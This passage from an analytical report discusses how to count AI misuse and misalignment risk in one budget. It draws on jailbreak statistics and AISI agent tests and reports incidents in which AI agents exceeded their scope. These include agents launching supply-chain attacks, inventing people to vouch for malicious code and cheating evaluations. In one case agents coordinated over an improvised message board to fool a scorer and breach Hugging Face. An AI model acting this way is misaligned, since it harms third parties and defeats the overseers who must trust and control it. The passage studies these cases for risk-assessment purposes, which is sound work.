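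The experiments have limits. Newer models have long replaced the ones that Jones and colleagues tested. The attackers in the experiments did not adapt, whereas a real attacker reads a refusal and tries something else, which makes later queries more dangerous than earlier ones. In the misalignment part, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the system prompts and questions that it then answered. A model may act differently when it has tools and a task than when it answers multiple-choice questions. The forecasts also assume that people send the same mix of queries after release as in the test.

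The forecasts also fell far short of the query volume of a popular chatbot. The largest deployments in the study were at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a billion queries is a million times the size of a 1,000-query test. Jones and colleagues think the curve could extend that far, but checking it would be prohibitively expensive. They also suggest updating the forecast during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk, which would be useful to a developer with a risk budget.

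Nobody appears to have published the same kind of forecast for a newer model. The nearest thing is a larger test described in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If none had failed, OpenAI could have claimed with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate was below about one in 12,000. At ten million tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean more than 800 failures daily.

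### One jailbreak for many attackers

The misuse formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. A published universal jailbreak breaks this assumption because it raises every later attacker's chance of success until the developer fixes the safeguards.

Let j be the probability that such a jailbreak gets out while a given version of the safeguards is in use. An attempt succeeds with probability p₀ if the safeguards hold and with a much higher probability p₁ if they do not. For simplicity, suppose the jailbreak is available from the start or not at all. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is then

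$$(1-j)\left[1-(1-p_0)^N\right] + j\left[1-(1-p_1)^N\right]$$

The second term has the same form as the misalignment risk, with j in place of m. It grows with the number of attempts, then levels off at j.

For an invented example, take a j of 10 per cent, a p₀ of 0.01 per cent and a p₁ of 5 per cent. The table compares this with attempts that have the same average chance of success but are independent:

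| Situation | Attempts | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 100 | 0.51 | 40% |
| Independent attempts | 200 | 1.02 | 64% |
| Shared jailbreak | 100 | 0.51 | 11% |
| Shared jailbreak | 200 | 1.02 | 12% |
| Shared jailbreak, repaired after 10 attempts | 100 | 0.06 | 5% |

With a shared jailbreak, doubling the number of attempts barely changes the chance of at least one success, although it still doubles the expected number of successes. A risk budget measured in probability of catastrophe would therefore need to count misuse risk for each version of the safeguards, plus a small amount for each attempt. A budget measured in expected harm could still count risk per attempt, but that risk would rise 500-fold on the day the jailbreak appeared. Fixing the jailbreak quickly would reduce the risk under either budget.

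Tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI) give some evidence of how large j is for real models. AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 announcement from the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. The time its specialists needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase.

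A 40-fold increase in search time does not imply a 40-fold reduction in risk, because only the first person has to do the search. If it takes ten hours and a thousand attackers then use the result, that is 36 seconds of searching per attacker. Some of the search can also be automated. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The value of j probably also depends on use, because a model with more users has more people trying to break it.

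Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4, on which each step is meant to be several times as serious as the last. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the full score for ease of access, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero.

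One of Anthropic's hypothetical examples is a jailbreak that lets a model find a particular famous software flaw. If no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, the jailbreak would have been severe then. Today it would rate zero, because every scanner detects the flaw. The misuse risk counted for a jailbreak can therefore fall without any change to the model or its safeguards. The scale is still an early draft. It rates jailbreaks that somebody has already found and provides no estimate of j.

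Developers can at least avoid repeating known weaknesses. OpenAI, for example, tested GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. If a developer skips such tests and reuses old safeguards on a new model, one jailbreak may work on both models, and the resulting risk would be counted against the shared safeguards rather than either model.

### Rates per run in AISI's agent tests

Tests of AI agents, which use tools to work through a task over many steps, show misaligned acts more realistically than multiple-choice questions do. The natural unit for counting in these tests is the run, which is one attempt by one agent at one task.

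In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network, with access to the real internet to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, or 8 per cent, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. This test led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating to "low".

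The average was 8 per cent of runs, but the rate varied widely between models. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

The ten runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these. As with a published jailbreak, one failure made others easier. Multiplying the failure rate per run by the number of runs could therefore underestimate failures among agents that can find one another's work.

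AISI then built a simulation of this kind of behaviour to test other models and published the result on 28 September 2026 as *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none.

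Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

The 29.2 per cent figure counts completed attacks, so it reflects both willingness to attack and the skill to succeed. A more capable model with the same inclinations would score higher. This doesn't matter for estimating harm, which requires both, but the rise from 6.3 per cent does not by itself show that Astra's aims are worse.

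AISI has also measured two less dramatic kinds of misbehaviour. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, covers shortcuts that models took in cybersecurity tests and that were out of scope or against the rules. Every model tested cheated in some runs, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates. AISI had earlier tested how often Claude models continued sabotage that was already under way.

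| Model | Unsanctioned acts on the real internet | Simulated out-of-scope attacks | Cheating in cyber tests | Continuing sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | – | – | 14.1% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 0% | 11.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% | 6.3% | 12.6% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 29.2% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | – | – | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | – | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | – | 9.1% | 0% |
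| Claude Mythos Preview | – | – | 7.8% | 7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 21% | – | – | – |

The rates in different columns measure different things, and even the order of the models varies. Mythos Preview cheated slightly less than Opus 4.7, but it continued sabotage in 7 per cent of cases and Opus 4.7 never did. The order of GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra depends on who tests them. In OpenAI's own tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the security company Socket. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes Astra as significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and office settings.

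Both sets of results could be correct. AISI designed its simulation around a failure it had already seen, while OpenAI had spent months training Astra to respect boundaries and may have tested situations closer to that training. Whatever the explanation, no single number describes how misaligned either model is.

### Combining a rate for each model with a count of runs

Assigning each model a fixed amount of risk, regardless of how often it runs, does not fit these results well. If runs are independent and all resemble AISI's simulation, an attack in a single run is almost five times as likely with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol. After ten runs, the chance of at least one attack would be 97 per cent with Astra and 48 per cent with Sol. After fifty runs, it would be above 95 per cent with both, though Astra would have carried out about fifteen attacks and Sol about three.

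In the terms of the misalignment formula, m is close to 1 for misbehaviour of this sort. Every model that AISI checked for cheating cheated at least sometimes. Once m is 1, the formula loses its cap and becomes

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

which is the misuse formula. The upper limit on misalignment risk is still valid, but a limit of 100 per cent is no use to anyone. For ordinary rule-breaking, a developer would do better to measure q for each model and multiply it by the number of runs. The rate then comes from training and the count from use.

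Counting misalignment risk once per model may still suit the catastrophic cases. A model that cheats in 10 per cent of cybersecurity tests may have no inclination to take over its developer's computers, and m for the risk of a takeover could be very small. But the two kinds of misalignment are hard to separate. AISI attributes the July behaviour to agents that persistently pursued their assigned task, with deception as a by-product, rather than to a separate hostile aim. A sufficiently capable agent could do catastrophic damage in the same way.

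AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it cheats, and concluded that the details of training strongly influence this rate. This supports using a separate rate for each model. It also means a developer cannot predict the next model's rate by extending a trend line.

### Why tests without safeguards do not give deployment rates

AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks, because it wanted to know what the models could do. To get from its results to a rate in ordinary use takes two more numbers:

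$$\text{rate in use} = \text{share of runs like the test} \times \text{rate in the test} \times \text{share that safeguards miss}$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one agent run in 100,000 puts a model in a situation like the simulation, and that safeguards miss one attack in 100. With 10 million runs a day, Astra would complete about two attacks a week. If the safeguards missed only one in 10,000, it would complete about one a year. Nobody outside the developers seems able to tell which miss rate is closer to the real one, and AISI's percentage would be the same with either.

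Several features of the tests probably raised the rates. In some of the July runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents how they could and could not use the internet, and AISI accepts that this may have contributed. But some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. The Astra runs started from a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so the permitted approaches seemed futile from the start.

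The error could also go the other way. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of the Astra result, because the model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were not real and acted differently. A model may attack more freely if it thinks it is in a game, or hold back if it suspects a safety test. AISI's cheating monitor also misses some cases, so the cheating rates are lower bounds.

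Capability tests for misuse need the same kind of conversion. In December 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. A developer who followed Anterola and colleagues in taking the chance of a successful attack straight from a network test would now have to set that chance at 100 per cent. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many reasons not to. The safeguards were off, no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

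In the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours, processed 73 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and cost $168. Such a run could begin with a single request, so a per-use charge that counted requests would be the same for it as for a question about the weather.

Tests without safeguards may be fairly realistic for one release condition, internal use. Developers and evaluators regularly run models internally with the classifiers off and with broad access to tools, and AISI warned after its July test that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings. Internal runs are far fewer than public ones, but a much larger share of them resemble the test, and fewer safeguards are in place to stop a misaligned act.

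## Records of use: what incidents show about each way of counting

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The model behind most of the attack never had a customer, so a per-use charge starting at release would have recorded nothing.

### One attack, two models, 700 agents

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which each agent must exploit a particular software flaw. The agents were supposed to work alone. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.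 Most were trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

According to OpenAI, the agents took control of parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. Nearly all the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

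As evidence about m, the chance that training produces a misaligned model, these 700 failures count as at most two, because all the attackers came from about two models. OpenAI would have learned more about those models from another 10,000 copies, but nothing about how often its training goes wrong.

For q, the rate per run, 700 runs would be excellent evidence if the agents had worked separately. Because they communicated, the runs are worth far fewer. If any two of n runs have a correlation of ρ, a standard correction gives the equivalent number of independent runs:

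$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

The 700 agents are equivalent to about ten independent ones if their correlation is 0.1, and to about 88 if it is 0.01. Both correlations are invented, and nobody appears to have estimated the real one.

A rate per run also needs the total number of runs. OpenAI redacted some of the figures, so Wijk and colleagues say only that there were at least tens of thousands of agents. About 3.5 per cent of them joined the attack if there were 20,000, and about 0.9 per cent if there were 80,000.

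### Shared disposition or communication

The agents may have attacked because they had the same disposition, or because they persuaded one another. The timing suggests that communication mattered a lot. Early on 11 July, about 20 per cent of the agents active on the board were working on Hugging Face. Then one agent found a way to extract data from the company's servers, another posted a confirmation, and within hours participation passed 90 per cent. Some agents also directed others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that originated with a single coordinator. A few gave up their own chance of passing the test to run experiments for the group.

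But the agents on the board were not a random sample of those OpenAI had launched, since most had found it while looking for ways to cheat. Two agents had also set up separate boards about five hours apart, the second without knowing of the first. One would expect both if the copies shared a disposition to look for such channels.

OpenAI's review of the training supports the same conclusion. Agents had used improvised message boards in training since May, and some got rewards for reaching beyond the tools they were supposed to use. In one of the training runs behind the research model, such probing became more common as training went on, and unauthorised communication became more serious.

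The transcripts of agents that used the board include 1,074 from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 95 per cent of the 700 attackers were copies of the research model, about 62 per cent of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29 per cent of Sol's. This comparison is rough because it uses rounded figures and the two groups may have had different amounts of time.

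The two explanations partly overlap, because a model can be disposed to act on other agents' messages. OpenAI believes that the improvised communication grew out of training in which agents worked together through an approved tool. A model like this may be fairly harmless when one copy runs alone but dangerous when a thousand copies can communicate. However, a reader of the report's forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, pointed out that one agent judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

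To separate the two causes, someone would have to run the same model on the same tasks without the board. Wijk and colleagues could not query the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

The test conditions mattered too. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, and at least some of those were impossible. This group accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with more time to work were also more likely to join the board. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when a model ran with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. That result is preliminary and comes from the company that sells those products. If it holds, no single risk figure for a model could fit both ordinary use and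 internal tests like those in July, where the risk would be far higher.

Counting misalignment risk at the end of training would also have been too late. By 26 May, agents in training runs had gained unauthorised access to the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity by agents in an earlier ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.

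On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's infrastructure. Models that use the same computers can therefore fail together even if they share no flaw from training.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

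Unusually, the total number of runs is known here. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But this rate is of limited use, because four of the six runs came from a single test scenario, in which a fictional company happened to share its name with a real website. It is also unclear how many of the 141,006 runs had internet access. Thezvi treats all of them as having it. If only a tenth did, the rate among those runs would be about one in 2,350.

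Anthropic considers the breaches "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding with the company that provided the test environments. The models had been instructed to break into a target, and they mistook the real computers they found for part of the exercise. Anthropic saw no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

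This explains how the breaches began better than it explains why some continued. Three models were involved, and each reacted differently to signs that the targets were real:

| Model | Runs | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised in every run that the system was real, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Suspected that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing in the simulation |
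| Internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet were real. It then published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic concedes that how far the model went fell short of ideal behaviour.

These were mostly accidents of affordances, because without the misconfiguration that left the connection open, the same models with the same dispositions would not have reached any of the three organisations. Disposition mattered for what happened next, and the table suggests that it differs between models, but each model faced a different scenario and Anthropic did not run a controlled comparison.

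A risk budget should probably assign part of the risk from such accidents to the test environment. A faulty environment adds risk to every model that a developer runs in it, and the developer can fix it without changing any of them. The Hugging Face case is different because OpenAI's agents broke through barriers that were in place. A developer who scales the risk assigned to a model by the affordances it has been given will therefore underestimate the risk from a model that can acquire more.

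Anthropic's breaches also show that a clean record can be misleading. The earliest happened in April, but Anthropic found none of them until late July, and the two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed either. Until then, anyone estimating a failure rate from the record would have counted these runs as successes.

Incident databases do not solve this problem, and can add another by listing the same events more than once. The incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists the same three breaches in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and again, a month later, in *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). Counting entries gives two incidents, counting victims gives three and counting runs gives six.

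### Misuse reports without a rate

For misuse, the main public records are threat reports, in which developers describe abuse they have detected and stopped. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a suspected state-sponsored group had used Claude in an espionage campaign to carry out attacks with considerable autonomy. Anthropic's next report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers activity it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. By then, the same way of working had spread to every class of attacker Anthropic investigated, from state services to lone individuals.

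In one case, a group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and automated much of the work. Its methods and targets matched those of Russian state espionage. In another case, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

These cases fit a count of attackers and campaigns better than a count of queries. An automated operation may send a huge number of queries and still be one campaign. The spread since November 2025 is also hard to reconcile with a fixed risk per query. Once one group shows that a method works and others publish tools that reproduce it, the next attacker needs less skill. The average risk per query can then rise even if the model and the number of queries stay the same.

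A query does not always come from the customer whose account it uses. One group of criminals stole a company's access key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If the company had been a vetted customer, a developer would have assigned those queries the low risk it assigns to queries from vetted users.

These reports don't appear to give enough information to calculate a misuse rate per query. The case studies count victims, stolen records and sometimes hours, but not the queries that the attackers sent or the total that Claude received. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable and new, and warns that they are not typical. If a company published its ten most striking cases every year, the count would stay at ten however much misuse there was.

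Only one of Anthropic's cases involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models. It was a case of illicit distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic attributes the lack of malicious cyber activity on these models partly to their safeguards. Without usage figures, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from the safeguards and how much from fewer users, less time in service or missed cases.

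Developers also publish more regular counts, which have the same gap. Anthropic sent 15,079 reports about child sexual abuse and exploitation to the US clearing house for such cases in the first half of 2026. It reported a figure of 5,005 for the second half of 2025. The threefold rise could come from three times as much abuse per user, three times as many users, or better detection. Most of the 2026 reports came from automatic matching against known material, so they are better evidence of what people uploaded than of what the model helped them do.

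### Eleven months without a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate them. Unlike in a threat report, the amount of use is known and there is no known harm. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable would-be attackers. The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging of suspicious exchanges.

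How much this adds to a risk budget depends on how one counts. The table uses the earlier invented misuse risk of 10⁻¹⁴ per query and treats each exchange as one query. Also for illustration, it assumes that the risk is a hundred times higher without the classifiers, and that one in a million contractors would attempt an attack, with a one in a thousand chance of success.

| Way of counting | Amount for the eleven months |
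|---|---|
| Harms found | 0 |
| Per-use charge, with classifiers assumed to work | 0.00013% |
| Per-use charge, corrected for the missing classifiers | 0.013% |
| Charge per attempt | 0.005% |
| Per-model charge for misalignment | no change |

During those eleven months, a developer with a split account would have deducted the smallest of the three positive amounts, because it believed the classifiers were working. It could have corrected the account a hundredfold only after finding the gap. In February, while the gap was still open, Anthropic published a risk assessment that did not consider the contractor platforms.

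Some evidence supports the zero in the first row. Anthropic had a model scan everything that people had typed on the platforms, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few could have served either good or bad purposes. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

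Even if the scan missed nothing, the record is weak evidence about rare catastrophes. Under the rule used for 4,602 clean demands, 133 million clean exchanges justify 99 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about one in 29 million. The rate in the worked example is about 3.5 million times lower than this limit. If we count people instead, 50,000 harmless contractors rule out, with the same confidence, a share of catastrophic attackers above about one in 11,000, but the real share in any large population is presumably far smaller. Both calculations also assume that any harm would have come to light by now.

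Release conditions can also be misleading. The contractors were a group the size of a town, with fewer safeguards than the public had. Because they were not members of the public, a simple account might still have counted them under internal use, for which Anterola and colleagues set the exposure multiplier close to zero, although their vetting was weaker than "internal" implies. Some contractors also obtained access to models outside their assigned work, including, for about two weeks, Mythos Preview without its blocking biological classifiers.

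### What the records leave out

Most of this evidence exists because a company chose to look for it and publish it. Anthropic reviewed its test runs after OpenAI's disclosure, and The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable to the account of the contractor gap. A developer that neither searches nor publishes will have the cleanest record. If regulators based per-model charges on disclosed incidents, they would penalise the companies that were most open.

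An outside investigation can still leave out the facts that matter most for a risk budget. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether misbehaviour stems from particular training runs and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. The first question bears on how much of the risk belongs to the model, and the second on how much harm to expect from it. Both questions were outside the scope that OpenAI had agreed with Wijk and colleagues.

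OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the investigators' report. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting decisions. For much of the analysis, they had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They caught several errors in the agents' work and expect that others remain.

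None of these records includes a catastrophe. Setting a risk budget for catastrophes requires an estimate of how often a breach leads to one, but the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches provide only four cases. If they were independent and comparable, four breaches without a catastrophe would justify 99 per cent confidence only that fewer than 68 per cent of such breaches end in one. Nobody believes the real figure is anywhere near that high, but the reasons for thinking so come almost entirely from arguments about capabilities and safeguards rather than from the record.

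## Whether one budget can hold both risks

The simplest argument for putting both risks in one budget is that a death from an engineered virus is the same harm whether a terrorist designed the virus with an AI model's help or a misaligned model designed it for its own ends. A budget measured in expected harm counts deaths or dollars, so it can add up harm from both causes.

### How separate limits hide a total

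Suppose a developer wants to keep the total risk of catastrophe below 0.3 per cent a year. (The percentages here and in the examples below are invented.) Its misuse and alignment teams each have a limit of 0.2 per cent. If each team estimates its risk at 0.18 per cent, both have met their limits, but the developer's total risk is 0.36 per cent. Neither team made a mistake, but nobody was responsible for adding the two figures.

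The same thing can happen across an industry. Developers often assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and some use their competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in at least six of the thirteen safety frameworks that existed in October 2025. It warns that companies may accept one small increase after another until the total is large. If six developers each accept an extra 0.05 percentage points, the total rises by 0.3 points, although nobody approved an increase of that size. Only an industry-wide budget would prevent this.

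Comparing a model with its competitors makes some sense for misuse, because an attacker who could get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more model. Williams and colleagues point out that total risk still rises if more people get access to risky models, or if attackers can combine two models with different strengths. The comparison makes much less sense for misalignment, because a second misaligned model adds another chance of catastrophe, however badly a competitor guards the first. A developer with a single budget should therefore not apply a discount for competitors' models to both risks.

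### Ngo's proposal to drop the distinction

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on his research at OpenAI, Richard Ngo goes further than a common budget and suggests that people stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment at all. He argues that AI systems are turning from tools into agents, and that misusing an agent mostly means telling it to do something harmful on its own. After that first step, events unfold much as they would if a misaligned agent had started by itself.

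He finds the same overlap in technical work. Monitoring users requires much of the same infrastructure as monitoring models. Finding inputs that might make a model suddenly behave differently is a similar problem whether an attacker planted the trigger or the model is hiding its aims. A hidden message from one AI that makes another misbehave works like a jailbreak.

Ngo thinks who is involved matters more for governance. Open models might help terrorists make biological weapons, but a state's military would have AI anyway, and open models might help others defend themselves against it. A misaligned model on a single server in the Bahamas is a very different threat from one deployed throughout a major military. He proposes focusing on "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of whether the humans or the AIs are in charge.

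OpenAI's reaction to two events in the summer of 2026 gives him some support. The attack on Hugging Face involved agents exceeding their instructions, while the possible hacking ability of Astra, then an upcoming model, was largely a misuse concern. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment during training.

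Counting coalitions would also avoid double counting, because a misaligned model that recruits a malicious person is one coalition. But Ngo would stop focusing on the first step, which determines whether the risk grows with the number of users. The definition also leaves out some threats, such as a person who wants to kill many people without gaining power, and perhaps the agents that broke into Hugging Face to fool a scorer.

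The usual reason for separating the two risks is that different measures reduce them. Checking a customer's identity does not address a model's aims, for example, and a model with good aims may still help a customer who lies convincingly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) has separate thresholds for models that could help people make weapons and for models that could sabotage important work. The measures against weapons include classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic recommends addressing sabotage by restricting and monitoring what models do inside the company, reviewing their code, and gathering evidence that they are not prone to deceive.

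However, the measures against the two risks overlap more as models become more capable. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers defend against outside attackers, malicious employees and the models themselves, with internal controls that bind even the chief executive. The difference in measures is therefore a good reason to enter the two risks separately, but not to give them separate budgets. A developer that improves its monitoring might have to lower both entries.

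### A misalignment estimate too uncertain to add

A more serious objection to one budget is that nobody knows m, the chance that training produced a misaligned model, to within a factor of ten. Suppose the budget is still 0.3 per cent, misuse accounts for 0.1 per cent, and experts can say only that m lies between 0.01 and 1 per cent. The total is then between 0.11 and 1.1 per cent. Even if the developer eliminated misuse, the total would be between 0.01 and 1 per cent, and the developer still could not tell whether it was within the budget.

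The result depends on which value of m the developer uses. Suppose m is as likely to be between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent as between 0.1 and 1 per cent, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale:

| Value used for m | m | Total with misuse | Within 0.3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.01% | 0.11% | Yes |
| Median | 0.1% | 0.2% | Yes |
| Mean | 0.215% | 0.315% | No |
| Highest | 1% | 1.1% | No |

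The mean is the right value for a budget in probability or expected harm, because an uncertain probability counts as its average. Misuse risk still matters at the mean, because halving it would bring the total down to 0.265 per cent, within the budget.

But about 91 per cent of that mean comes from the upper half of the range, where the evidence is weakest. If the experts had put the upper end at 2 per cent instead of 1, the mean would be about 0.38 per cent, and the developer would be over budget even without any misuse. It is hard to imagine an audit or test that would let an expert determine whether the upper end should be 1 or 2 per cent.

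Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, note that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad plausible range rather than a clear line, and they recommend generous safety margins. A developer that took this advice to the extreme and always used the highest value would have to count the model's risk as 1 per cent. It then couldn't run the model under a 0.3 per cent budget, even internally.

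Separate budgets would leave m just as uncertain, but they would keep that uncertainty from obscuring progress on misuse, where red teams can at least measure how long an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. Misuse is only relatively easy to measure, since Anterola and colleagues' estimate of its harm also spans a factor of ten.

### Size, reversibility and trade

The harms may also differ too much in size to add together. Suppose a typical misuse catastrophe would kill a million people and a typical misalignment catastrophe a billion. A 0.1 per cent chance of the misuse catastrophe amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, and a 0.01 per cent chance of the misalignment catastrophe to 100,000. The misuse risk would use ten times as much of the budget as the misalignment risk if the budget were set in probability of catastrophe, but only a hundredth as much if it were set in expected deaths.

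Expected harm accounts for differences in size, if someone can estimate them, but it does not account as easily for whether the harm can be reversed. The survivors of a terrible attack can change the rules, but they might not be able to after a permanent loss of control over AI. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* notes that a central bank can inject money into the banking system if the safety buffers fail, but that no equivalent exists once a misaligned system has spread.

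Still, dividing the budget by cause is a poor way to protect against irreversible harm. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers damage far beyond that of Covid-19, and some of that damage might be permanent. Hugging Face, by contrast, could repair its systems after an attack by misaligned agents. A developer worried about irreversible harm would do better to limit it directly, whatever its cause.

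A single budget also lets a developer use a reduction in one risk to justify an increase in the other. Suppose better classifiers reduce misuse risk from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, and the developer uses the freed 0.08 percentage points to give its internal agents more access. If both estimates are right, the total risk has not changed. But the estimate of the reduction is based on tests of the classifiers, while the estimate for the extra access rests largely on argument. The developer also has an incentive to keep that second estimate low, since nobody can easily check it.

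Banks have used this kind of freedom to choose favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Under the latest Basel rules, the international standards for bank capital, a bank that uses its own models must count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5 per cent of the figure from the standard method. A risk budget could have a similar floor. If outside reviewers put a model's misalignment risk at 0.2 per cent, the developer would have to count at least 0.145 per cent against the budget, however good its arguments for a lower figure. Someone would first have to devise a standard method for estimating misalignment risk, because none exists yet.

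### Cases that belong to both risks

Some catastrophes could involve both misuse and misalignment. If a thief steals a model's weights and uses them in an attack, that is misuse, and Anthropic's policy deals with theft in its thresholds for weapons. But the stolen model may also be misaligned, and it would now be running on a computer where nobody monitors it. If the model copied out its own weights and gave them to the thief, misalignment led to the misuse.

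Deliberately engineered misalignment is another mixed case. If an employee secretly trains a model to serve him, he is misusing an AI system, but the model also has aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic assesses this in the misalignment part of its August 2026 report. Another company could just as reasonably count it as misuse by an insider.

Separate budgets make it easier to miss a case such as the theft of a model's weights, and counting it twice is safer than missing it. If there is a 1 per cent chance that somebody steals the weights and a 2 per cent chance that a theft leads to catastrophe, theft adds 0.02 per cent to the risk of catastrophe. Neither team will include this if the misuse team looks only at customers and the alignment team looks only at the company's own computers.

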